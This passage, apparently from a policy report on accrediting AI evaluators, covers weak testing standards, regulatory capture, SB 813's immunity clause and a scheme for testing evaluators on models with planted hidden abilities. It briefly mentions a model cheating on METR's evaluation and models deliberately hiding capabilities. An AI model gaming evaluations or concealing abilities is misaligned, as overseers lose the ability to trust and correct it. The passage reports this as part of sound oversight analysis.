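The main objection is that an accreditor would have little to check evaluators against. Brown himself calls the field "the Wild West" because no firm standard defines sufficient testing. He considers agents especially hard to test because they can face so many situations that outside auditors may only be able to test parts of the system separately. Vulcan's co-founder Alex Leung told The Straits Times that many testers just run public benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts on a client's system, which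 he considers only a starting point. An accreditor that took common practice as its standard could end up approving this kind of work.

Experienced evaluators can also disagree for good reasons. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Certifying METR's staff as competent would not have settled which figure readers should use.

Another risk is **capture**, in which the companies that a scheme is supposed to regulate gain control of its rules. This is hard to avoid because few people know enough to write the criteria, and those who do often work for evaluators or developers. Established evaluators might favour criteria that suit their own methods or require a long track record, and developers might favour criteria that exclude their harshest critics. An expensive approval process would also drive away small companies. Singapore's decision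 to charge no fees reduces the cost of approval but doesn't affect who writes the criteria.

**False confidence** would be more dangerous, because people might relax other precautions once an approved evaluator had cleared a model. The original version of SB 813 shows how a law could encourage this. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), it gave civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model that an approved private organisation had certified. This would have given developers a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and certifiers competing for clients a reason to be lenient. A later draft replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The summary of the enacted law includes neither the immunity nor the presumption.

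Fathom points out that accountants built their shared standards, licences and independence rules over decades, often after a crisis, so AI evaluators need not wait for perfect methods before they start. But existing licences and standards did not prevent Arthur Andersen's failure as Enron's auditor.

The case for waiting is stronger for some requirements than for others. An accreditor does not need a mature science of capability evaluation to check whether a company protects confidential data, has conflicts of interest or can keep a model away from real systems. Given the break-ins of 2026, there is little reason to delay the containment check. Certifying that a company can reliably rule out a dangerous capability would be premature, because nobody has shown that any evaluator can do that.

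Skill at finding capabilities falls in between, and an accreditor could test it directly by giving evaluators models with hidden but harmless abilities. Suppose a good evaluator finds 90% of these abilities and a poor one finds 60%, and that each result is independent:

| Test | Pass mark | Good evaluator passes | Poor evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 models with hidden abilities | 8 found | 93% | 17% |
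| 20 models with hidden abilities | 16 found | 96% | 5% |

Testing candidates on ten models would screen out most poor evaluators, and testing them on 20 would screen out almost all. The accreditor should also include some models with nothing hidden, or an evaluator could pass by claiming to find something every time. The accreditor would need new models for each round, because candidates might tell each other what they found.

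A planted ability may be easier to find than one that a model is deliberately hiding, so passing would not prove that an evaluator could find the hardest cases. But it would be better evidence of skill than a PhD or a place on a register, and a new company could pass without knowing anyone at a developer.
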